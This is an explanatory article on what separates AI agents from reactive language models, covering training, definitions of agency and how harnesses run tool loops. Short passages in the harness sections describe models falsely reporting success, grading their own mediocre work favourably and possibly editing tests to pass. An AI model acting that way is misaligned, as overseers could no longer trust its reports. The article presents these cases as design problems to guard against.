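# What Distinguishes AI Agents from Reactive Generative Models: Multi-Step Action, Retrieval and Reasoning About Unanticipated Situations

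## What a generative model does and what an agent adds

A generative model learns from many examples to produce text, images or other data resembling them. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are generative models for text. People often use such a model reactively, which means it produces one output in response to a prompt and does nothing more until it receives another. An AI agent chooses actions toward a goal over several steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most of today's agents have a language model at their core, and the same model can answer a question in a chat window and, inside other software, search for flights and book one.

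Evaluating such a system involves determining whether it works as an agent and whether any success on unfamiliar problems comes from flexible reasoning or from reusing learned patterns. Both answers depend on how the underlying model produces text.

### A single call to a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. This process produces poems, computer programs and travel plans alike, one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

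The context window is the text a model can consider at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers, describes it as a "working memory", separate from the data the model trained on. Anthropic's larger windows hold up to a million tokens. Everything counts toward the limit, including the instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents and the model's own output. A larger window does not guarantee better answers, because accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect developers call context rot.

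Answering a prompt does not change a model's weights, and the model keeps nothing after the call ends. A chat program appears to remember a conversation because it resends the whole conversation with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to do this, and adds that they can write the earlier replies in the transcript themselves. A trial feature now lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation for five minutes after the last request, but this storage is outside the model and does not change its weights.

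### Where the weights come from

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across enormous quantities of text and the training program adjusts the weights to make the real next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently and has a great deal of parametric knowledge, meaning information stored in the weights.

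Developers then refine the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes outputs like those more likely. The score may reflect human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of the answer, so nobody has to write out the steps to reach it.

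Reinforcement learning of this second sort produced the reasoning models. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long one. Each step helps because it enters the context window and so affects everything the model writes afterward. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answers "a sugar cube" and then explains how a white cube can count as dark. The reasoning system considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares how well they fit, and settles on the coffee bean. A single riddle doesn't show how much chains of thought help in general, and the report also notes that they can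 become repetitive or irrelevant. However long the chain is, it is still part of one output to one prompt, and the model receives no new information from outside while writing it.

### Counting success over several tries

Because the choice of tokens is partly random, the same model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem they draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

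$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the pool are all wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this form over the simpler 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p set to the observed success rate, because the simpler form consistently underestimates pass@k. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 sampled programs pass their tests, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is a little over 0.94.

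The gap between those two figures helps in judging what training has added. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Sampled at random, the base model solved 23.5% of them on a single try and all 29 when given 64 tries. For those problems, training had made the model reliably produce solutions it could already find in some of its tries. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether reinforcement learning also creates abilities that the base model lacked, and pass@k cannot settle the question alone. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that a large number of tries will produce right answers by accident where few answers are possible. On a four-option multiple-choice question, for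 example, 64 random guesses almost always include the right one.

### Arranging a trip, twice

Suppose someone asks for a three-day trip to Lisbon in March for under 900 euros. A model in reactive use writes an itinerary from what it learned in training about geography, transport and food. The itinerary may be good, but the fares are guesses and the hotel may have closed since the training data was collected. Only the user can check these details against the world, so any errors go unnoticed until the user tries to book. The user then has to prompt the model again for a second itinerary.

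An agent starts from the same request, but the model runs inside a harness, the software that calls it in a loop, supplies its tools and manages its memory. The harness passes the model the request and descriptions of the tools, say a flight search, a hotel search and a booking form. The model first outputs a tool call, structured text that names the flight search and fills in the dates. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context window. The cheapest flight lands after midnight, so the model next searches for hotels with late check-in. Those hotels cost too much, so it searches for flights a day earlier. The harness may ask for the user's approval before paying. The full record of actions and results is called the trajectory.

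An agent can make one step depend on what an earlier step found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating a single search will not answer the question unless the model already has the name in its weights. They therefore extend pass@k with a second number, T, the rounds of interaction each attempt may use.

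Zhai and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 of these chained questions, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds per attempt. The starting model solved 77 at least once, and a version trained to search through reinforcement learning solved 81, gaining five and losing one. They interpret this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the numbers are small for such a claim. On 100 mathematics problems that didn't involve the search tool, the trained version gained three and lost three, which suggests that chance alone can change several results. A comparison with a third version, trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions, gives a firmer result. The reinforcement learning version solved nine chained questions that the imitation version did not, and the reverse was true of one.

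### What lies in the weights and what lies outside

The two Lisbon systems could contain the same weights. Anthropic sells access to its models both through direct prompting and inside a ready-made harness. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

An agent needs no new kind of neural network, but it does need software around the network. Sources disagree about whether this makes the difference architectural, mostly because they use the word differently. IEEE's overview *Agentic AI* calls the difference "behavioral rather than architectural" and dates the current form of agent to 2023, when models became reliable enough at producing tool calls to drive the loop. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes agency as an architectural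 capability, but uses "architecture" to mean the surrounding software. In Alenezi's account, the model never executes a tool. It emits a request, and separate code checks the request against the rules, carries it out and returns the result.

In the Lisbon case, the harness runs the loop, enforces permissions, stores any notes kept between sessions, and limits how long the agent can operate. The weights determine which tool call the model makes at each step, and whether it improves a failed search or repeats it.

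That boundary has moved. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces how early agents relied on handwritten scripts for planning, tool use and memory, and how reinforcement learning has since trained much of this into the model. The paper calls an agent "model-native" when its policy, the rule for choosing actions, is the model's own. The term fairly describes how the agent chooses actions, but the searching and booking still happen outside the model. A good model can still perform badly in a poor harness, so an agent's test score reflects both.

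### An older meaning of "reactive"

Artificial intelligence researchers described agents long before language models existed, and they used the word "reactive" differently. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook, use an automated taxi to explain the main types of agent. A simple reflex agent follows condition–action rules, such as braking when the car in front brakes. A slightly more complex design keeps some internal state, such as the previous camera frame, so that it can detect a brake light coming on. A goal-based agent works out what each possible action would lead to and picks one that serves its goal. If it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, which changes all the behaviour that depends on braking. The designer of a reflex taxi would have to rewrite many rules to get the same effect.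 A utility-based agent also ranks the outcomes, so it prefers a quick and safe route to one that merely reaches the destination.

Designs that reason about goals in this way are deliberative. In the 1980s they ran into trouble in robotics because planning proved very hard and plans computed in advance did not suit surroundings that kept changing. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, reported robots that moved around ordinary offices unsupervised and without a central planner. Many simple activities ran in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. A later historical study with the same main title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes a passage in which Brooks rejects explicit representations of goals but allows partial models of the world.

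Those robots were reactive because they acted without planning. Current writing uses the word differently. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) calls generative AI reactive because it waits for a prompt. A system can be reactive in one sense and not the other. A Brooks robot acted all day without a prompt or a plan, whereas a reasoning model in a chat window waits for a prompt but can then write an elaborate plan, even if it never acts on it. Reactive use of a generative model means only that the model answers when prompted, however much reasoning goes into the answer.

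### Acting at length and coping with the unfamiliar

Russell and Norvig also give an example of an agent that takes many steps with no flexibility. A dung beetle digs its nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. This works in normal conditions, but if someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle walks on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest with nothing. A software agent that completes a fifty-step procedure may be just as inflexible, and the number of steps alone does not show whether it is.

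A model can also solve new problems without acting as an agent. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that sets new problems every year. The task was to write proofs, which required no retrieval or outside action. It is harder to say how unfamiliar the problems were, because there are decades of published examples in the same style.

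Training coverage is the range of problems and procedures that a model's training has made familiar. A problem is out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from the training data in content, form, length or required procedure. Pattern matching means choosing a response because the problem resembles familiar ones, whether or not the resemblance matters. Flexible reasoning means choosing and combining methods according to what the problem requires, including when a familiar response would be wrong. The two give the same answers on ordinary problems. If a strike closes Lisbon's airport, an agent that keeps searching for flights on other dates is matching a pattern. An agent that switches to trains may be reasoning, but taking the train is a common enough response to a strike that the agent could have memorized it during training.

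Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define coverage and pattern matching more narrowly and exactly in a toy setting. Each problem is a row of three symbols. A hidden table turns the first two into an intermediate value, and a second table combines that value with the third symbol to give the answer. Suppose that in the training data, the pairs AB and CD lead to the same answer whenever the same third symbol follows. A learner can then treat the pairs as interchangeable and predict the answer to ABX after seeing CDX. Coverage is the set of all problems that chains of such substitutions can reach from the training examples.

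Chang and colleagues trained small models from scratch. The models learned problems inside coverage, and learned them faster when more examples supported the substitution. Outside coverage, their accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long they were trained. Because the tables were random, the models had no other way to work out those answers, so the result shows the limit of one mechanism and leaves open whether large models have others. The experiments also show that a problem can count as in-distribution by the usual standard and still be poorly covered. This happens when the training data contains too few cases in which the problem's first two symbols and another pair lead to the same answer when followed by the same third symbol. An algorithm can compute the boundary of coverage for these toy tasks, but outsiders have to infer it from behaviour for commercial models because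 developers disclose little about their training data.

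## Deciding whether a system is an agent

Researchers have disagreed about how to define an agent for more than thirty years, and the same system can still count as an agent under one definition but not another. In *Intelligent agents: theory and practice*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed other AI researchers. They worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term, and listed the properties of an agent to prevent this.

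### Four properties and a loop

Wooldridge and Jennings list autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability as properties of an agent. An autonomous system operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. A reactive system perceives its surroundings and responds in time when they change. Reactivity in this sense is a strength, and a model that runs only when prompted has little of it. A pro-active system takes the initiative toward a goal. Their example was an imaginary digital assistant that starts comparing travel options, without being asked, when its user's conference paper is accepted. A system with social ability interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.

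Autonomy alone is a weak test. In a later textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge (1999) counts a thermostat as an agent, along with a small program that watches for new email and changes an icon. Wooldridge reserves the term "intelligent agent" for systems that also have the other three properties, and argues that it is hard to balance two of them, pursuing goals and reacting to change. An ordinary procedure pursues a goal but relies on conditions staying the same while it runs, whereas a purely reactive system responds to every change and may never finish anything. The chapter also describes "functional systems", which take an input x, return f(x) and stop. A compiler is the standard example. A single call to a language model also fits this description, apart from the randomness in its output.

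Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary software. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues "its own agenda", and acts so as to affect what it senses in the future. The last condition is the main one that excludes ordinary software. A payroll program, for example, reads the hours worked and issues payments, but the payments do not change the hours it will read next month. A thermostat's heating does change the next temperature reading, so the thermostat again qualifies. "Its own agenda" might exclude it, but the phrase is hard to apply, since a person sets the thermostat's target temperature just as a person tells a travel agent to find a trip to Lisbon.

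### Who determines the path

Engineers who build on language models tend to ask more narrowly whether the model chooses its own steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) calls a system an agent if the model does, and a workflow if code written in advance determines the order of model calls and tool uses. In one of its example workflows, the model drafts an outline, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and the model then writes the document. In another, the model sorts a customer's message into a category, and the code runs the steps written for that category. In both, the model cannot add a step that the developer left out.

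Two of the patterns Anthropic classifies as workflows are not clearly either workflows or agents. In the first, an orchestrator model may break a task into subtasks that nobody specified in advance and hand them to other model calls. The code fixes the overall structure, but the model chooses many of the steps. In the second, the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats. The criticism changes the next draft, but the code determines that a draft comes next. A system can therefore use feedback without choosing its own steps, so any test for agents has to check for each ability separately.

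A developer can usually apply the division just by reading the code, but it does not distinguish systems by the consequences of their actions. For example, it puts an agent confined to a disposable test folder in the same class as one with access to a company's bank account.

### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the single label with a profile. They compare seven definitions, including the ones by Franklin and Graesser and by Wooldridge, and draw out four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5:

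- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. The scale adapts the levels used for self-driving cars and runs from complete dependence on a person to operating with no oversight at all.
- Efficacy combines how much the system can alter its environment with how consequential that environment is. Limited powers in a simulation score 1, and the same limited powers in the physical world score 3.
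- Goal complexity rises from one goal pursued directly to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order.
- Generality is the range of different tasks the system can handle.

They then score four systems. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. In the same order, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 2, 2, 3 and 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3, 3, 4 and 3, and a Waymo self-driving car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. These scores don't produce a single ranking. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on everything except autonomy, even though AlphaGo chooses a series of moves in response to an opponent while ChatGPT-3.5 only answers a prompt and waits for the next one.

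The scores are judgements, and some are open to dispute. A 3 for goal complexity requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say ChatGPT-3.5 cannot do once the goals become complex enough. The efficacy scale also has no obvious category for software that acts on other software. Its middle category covers systems that affect the world only through human intermediaries, and its top category covers systems that handle tangible objects. An agent that deletes a live customer database fits neither category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy matrix as initial guidance and say the dimensions still need consistent measures.

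### The causal test

None of these criteria distinguishes a system that pursues an outcome from one that merely produces it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

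Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

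and if it heads left, 0.30. Now move the cheese so that q = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change heads left. The same happens if q stays at 0.9 and the ice gets so slippery that p drops to 0.25, because heading left then usually lands the mouse on the right.

The full procedure repeats this for every part of the system, changing how one variable works while holding the rest fixed and recording whether any decision rule shifts. It can also show what a decision is for. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops caring about the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct picture under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and can find out about the changes. In one of their examples, which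 breaks a further assumption, a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, and the procedure identifies only a single agent.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

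Language-model agents are harder to classify because their weights are frozen too, but the results of earlier actions can still change later ones. Anthropic's engineers encountered a small, unplanned version of the test while building a coding agent. The agent could use file paths relative to its current folder, so the same path pointed somewhere else after the agent changed folders, and the model made mistakes. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the errors stopped. In this case the designers did the adapting, as they do with the thermostat.

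### How much depends on the frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) build on this to argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame. For them, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires a prior commitment, that the choice of commitment is arbitrary, and that the commitments together form the reference frame.

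Their argument about the boundary is strong. Whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it depends on what the person is using it for. In the Lisbon example, the model alone only produces text, but the model and its harness together book a flight. They also point out that any behaviour can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees. The formal version in reinforcement learning is that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. Adaptation raises a similar problem, because a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, and an observer has to decide whether that counts as adapting.

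Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer neither a proof nor a formal definition of a frame. The argument is weakest in calling the choice of frame "arbitrary", because a verdict can depend on a choice without every choice being equally good. Wooldridge and Jennings quote an older example in which a light switch is a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. This description is coherent, but it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the wiring diagram. Abel and colleagues raise predictive power as a possible basis for choosing a frame, but leave the question open.

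It helps to compare two systems under several frames, each of which sets the system's boundary and what counts as adaptation. One such pair is a coding agent that edits files and runs tests, and a fixed retrieval pipeline that searches a document store once, pastes the results into a prompt and has the model answer. If the boundary encloses each model and its harness for the length of one task, only the coding agent adapts, because it changes its next edit when a test fails, while the pipeline goes through the same steps whatever the search returns. If the boundary also includes the developers, both systems adapt, because the developers would rewrite either one if it stopped working. If adaptation means a change in the weights, neither does. The labels change, but in all three frames the coding agent adapts whenever the pipeline does. Comparisons between systems therefore seem to depend less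 on the frame than labels do, though three frames are too few to prove it.

Anyone classifying a system should therefore state the system's boundary, the period considered and what counts as adaptation. For most practical purposes, it is sensible to consider the model plus its harness over a single task, and to count a different choice of next action as adaptation.

### Four questions in order

The first thing to determine is what chooses the system's next step. Reading the harness code is often enough to determine this. If the code is not available, an evaluator can run the system on varied tasks and compare the trajectories. A workflow will follow the same sequence each time, or one of a few fixed branches.

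The next step is to test whether feedback alters the system's choice. The tester can replace a tool's real result with a different one, such as an empty list of flights, and see whether the next action changes. A more demanding check, closer to the causal test, alters what the tool does and gives the system enough information to notice. A single success on this check shows little, because the system may have been about to change course anyway, so the tester should repeat the run with and without the alteration.

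The next step is to list what the system can change, starting from its permissions, and to note which changes it could not undo. The last step is to establish when the system stops. It may stop after a fixed last step, when the model judges the task complete, when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds, or when a person steps in. Anthropic recommends limiting the number of rounds even for agents that normally decide when they have finished.

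The order matters because the answers to the first two questions determine whether the system is an agent, and the other two describe how much it can do and how much oversight it needs.

| System | Who chooses the next step? | Does feedback alter it? | What can it change? | When does it stop? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A fixed rule | Yes, through the temperature | The heating | When someone turns it off | Agent only on broad definitions |
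| One-shot chatbot | No one; there is one step | No | Nothing directly; its answer may influence the reader | After one output | Not an agent |
| Fixed retrieval pipeline | The developer's code | No; results change the answer, not the steps | Nothing directly | After the last coded step | Workflow |
| Chatbot with search | The model, between searching again and answering | Yes | Little outside its own context window | When it answers or reaches a search limit | Agent with narrow powers |
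| Coding agent | The model, among reading, editing and running code | Yes, including failed tests | Files, and whatever else its permissions allow | When it judges the work done, reaches a limit or a person intervenes | Agent |

The classification of a chatbot with search is the most likely to change when the specific product is examined. Some products let the model search repeatedly and rephrase failed queries. Others automatically run one search for every message, so they are retrieval pipelines with a chat interface.

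### Where the criteria give different answers

The definitions differ most on the thermostat. It is an agent under Wooldridge's definition and arguably under Franklin and Graesser's, but it fails the causal test unless the test includes its designers. The older definitions require a system to keep acting on its surroundings, while the causal test requires that it would find another way to act. The causal test is more useful for judging modern software because many ordinary programs run in a loop.

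The one-shot chatbot has no loop, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a middling score on every dimension, partly because its answers can influence what people think and do. They hedge by calling their four cases agents or "proto-agents". Nearly everyone would count the coding agent as an agent, but a strict reader of the 1995 list could object that it waits for instructions before it starts, unlike the assistant that planned a trip unprompted. Social ability hardly helps with classification. Wooldridge says it involves negotiating with others who have their own aims, not just exchanging data, and a competent coding agent may never need to negotiate.

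These cases are better described by degrees of agency than by a plain yes or no. The orchestrator pattern sits between workflow and agent, and a change of tools or permissions can move the same model a long way along the scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that rules based on one label would put the same burden on harmless and dangerous systems. A scale of degrees still needs a minimum requirement, and theirs excludes anything that has no goal or cannot affect its environment. For software built on language models, the loop is a better requirement. If results never influence the choice of the next step, the system is not an agent, however capable its model or wide its permissions. An evaluator who gives it a low score instead of a "no" may go on to test it for abilities it cannot show.

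### "AI agent" and "agentic AI"

Surveys published in 2025 and 2026 define "AI agent" and "agentic AI" in incompatible ways. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025) defines an AI agent as a modular system that automates a specific task, and agentic AI as a system of several agents that collaborate, divide up work and share persistent memory. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes the two mainly by their level of autonomy, reasoning and coordination. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) applies "agentic AI" to language-model agents in general, including those with a single loop. IEEE treats multiple agents as optional. Anthropic's term "agentic systems" is broader still and includes workflows.

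A single coding agent therefore counts as agentic AI in some of these surveys and not in others, and Anthropic calls a fixed chain of prompts an "agentic system" but not an agent. Haque and colleagues note that writers often use "AI agents" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, so they searched for both terms and then removed articles that dealt only with AI agents. That exclusion relies on a distinction that, by their own account, much of the literature does not make. They also say that AI agents do only basic planning within a single task and that dynamic replanning belongs to agentic AI, yet a lone coding agent replans whenever a failed test sends it to a different file.

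*Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) objects that researchers already had a name for several interacting agents, "multi-agent systems", and decades of work on them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) warns that benchmark designers build different assumptions about agents into their tests, so the results may not measure the same thing, and that policymakers may write rules around incomplete or outdated definitions. The older vocabulary avoids most of these problems, because "agent" can cover one loop and "multi-agent system" several. Autonomy is then a separate matter, since five agents following a rigid script may have less of it than one agent working alone.

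## Building an agent from a language model

The harness that turns a language model into an agent can be a short program. Most of the engineering goes into deciding which actions to allow, how much of the growing prompt to keep, and when to stop.

### The loop

In a single call, a model with weights θ receives a prompt x and produces an output y:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

An agent calls the same model repeatedly on a changing input. Let h₁ be the starting history, which contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Each round t then goes as follows:

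1. The model picks an action, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$.
2. If the action is a final answer, or the harness has reached a limit, the loop stops.
3. Otherwise the harness executes the action and obtains an observation, $o_t$.
4. The harness appends both, so that $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$, and the next round begins.

New information enters only through the observations, which are usually incomplete. Arunkumar and colleagues treat the agent's environment as partly observable, because the agent never receives the full state of the world, only what its actions have revealed so far.

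Suppose a hotel's booking program charges for two nights when a guest stays three, and the stay runs over the last weekend of March. A coding agent might produce this trajectory:

| t | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the billing code | The charge is the room rate times the result of a night-counting function |
| 2 | Edit the billing code to add one night | File saved |
| 3 | Run the tests | The March stay is now right, but a three-night stay in June costs four nights |
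| 4 | Read the night-counting function | It measures the hours from midnight to midnight, divides by 24 and drops the remainder |
| 5 | Undo the first edit and count calendar dates instead | File saved |
| 6 | Run the tests | All pass |
| 7 | Tell the user what was wrong | The loop ends |

The model first guessed that the program was always one night short, but the June result disproved this. The real cause was that European clocks go forward on the last Sunday in March, so those three nights last 71 hours, and 71 divided by 24 rounds down to two. A single call with only the billing code in its prompt could easily have returned a fix that added one night. It might have found the real cause if the prompt had also included the night-counting function, but someone would have had to know to include it.

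### How a tool call works

The model cannot run a test itself. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does it. The harness sends the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and the accepted parameters for each. To run the tests, the model writes something like this (slightly simplified):

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "shell",
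  "arguments": {"command": ["pytest", "test_billing.py"]},
  "call_id": "call_3"
}
```

The harness reads this text, runs the command on the user's computer and appends the output under the same `call_id`, which ties the result to the request. Other tools can run elsewhere, such as web search on OpenAI's servers or tools on outside servers that users connect. Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only Codex's own shell tool, so the outside tools need their own safeguards.

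The model also receives errors as observations. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system in which every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string. If the machine running the code crashes, the harness returns an error message in place of the result, and the model can try again.

A system's log can be full of tool calls even if the model received no feedback, so someone who sees only the log could mistake a fixed pipeline for an agent. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found an example in one called Agentless. When Agentless runs on Anthropic's models, it answers every edit request with the same success message and applies the edits afterward, so the model never sees the edited file.

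### Choosing the tools

The agents in Rombaut's sample give their models between zero and 37 tools. In Aider, which provides none, the user picks the files and the model writes its edits as plain text. Mini-swe-agent, the smallest agent that leaves navigation to the model, has one tool, the command line. The number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do, because a command line is enough to read, search, edit and run code.

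The form of a tool's input can matter more. Five of the agents let the model edit a file by quoting the exact text to replace. According to Rombaut, this is because their developers separately discovered that exact matching is more reliable than line numbers, which change whenever an earlier edit adds or removes a line.

Too few tools can leave a model unable to correct a mistake. AutoCodeRover gives its model eight search tools in one phase and none in the next, when the model writes the fix. If the search missed the relevant file, the model can no longer open it. Broad tools avoid this problem but make errors more harmful. Codex can run almost any command, so a second model, which can also make mistakes, scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks calls that score above 80.

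### Keeping the history short

Long tasks outgrow the context window. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) gives the example of an agent comparing eight reviews of ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. Reading them all takes about 329,000 tokens before the agent has written anything. The harness therefore has to send the model a shortened history.

The mildest method is to clear old tool results. The harness replaces each one with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call, so the model can repeat the call if it needs the result again. Anthropic's version starts clearing at 100,000 tokens by default and keeps the three most recent results. It is safe to clear a document that the agent can reread, but much less safe to clear an error message that appeared only once.

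Compaction replaces the whole history with a summary, usually one the model writes. This shortens everything, including the model's own reasoning, but can drop a detail that matters later. In the hotel example, the summary might include the change to the billing code but omit the June failure, and the model might then try the same fix again. Rombaut found that most of the agents that summarise do not check the result. Gemini CLI does, using an extra model call to look for lost information. mini-swe-agent has no compaction and crashes when the window is full.

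The harness usually triggers compaction when the history passes a set length. The model could instead choose the timing, since it uses the information, but *CTXAgent* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models with a compaction tool did not recognise, unless prompted, that their context had degraded. *CTXAgent* tests seven newer models by planting facts, one-time observations and standing rules in long coding tasks that can fail if the model loses one of them. Evaluators can use the same design to catch summaries that read well but omit a detail needed in a later step.

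Anthropic's managed agents keep a complete log outside the context window, and the harness can fetch earlier events from it. This makes a poor summary less harmful, though something still has to prompt a search for the details the summary left out.

Agents can also write notes to files, which last from one session to the next. In He's example, an agent that has noted the killifish's lifespan of four to six months does not have to reread the review in its next session. Gemini CLI lets the model add notes to a project file that every later session loads, so a mistaken note keeps causing problems in later sessions. Codex reduces this risk by ranking its stored memories by use and deleting stale ones.

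### Handing work to other instances

An agent can delegate part of a task to a second instance of the model, which has its own context window and returns only its conclusions. This keeps the main agent's history short, but the main agent doesn't receive anything the second instance leaves out.

Delegation also lets one instance check another's work. An engineer at Anthropic built a harness with three roles. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported bugs. The engineer separated the generator from the evaluator because models asked to grade their own work praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. At first the evaluator was lenient too. It found real bugs, but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer made it stricter by rewriting its instructions over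 several rounds.

The engineer compared this harness with a single agent by asking each for a program that makes simple video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three-role harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. Each was run only once, and the person who designed the harness judged the results. The single agent did not get the larger budget, so the improvement may have come from the division of labour or simply from doing much more work.

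### Deciding when to stop

Codex ends its turn when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, so the model decides when the job is done. A model may stop too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic's engineers had to clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a handover note.

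A model may also report a success that never happened. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) calls a polite instruction not to do this the weakest control, and recommends that ordinary code compare the model's report with the real state of the system. It defines a harness as including some control of this kind, along with the loop, the tools and context management. In the hotel example, the harness could rerun the tests before accepting the final message. The agent must not be able to edit those tests, or it could make them pass without fixing the program.

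Other agents go on too long. Rombaut cites research on coding agents in which failed trajectories were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones, and another study in which failing agents kept repeating the same actions. Limiting the number of rounds reduces the wasted work, but a low limit also cuts off attempts that would have succeeded.

### WebGPT, ReAct and Toolformer

Developers first got models to act in a loop by training them, and later by prompting them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, quote a passage or stop browsing. At each step it received a prompt summarising the current state, and it had no access to earlier information that the summary left out. It learned to use the commands by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations.

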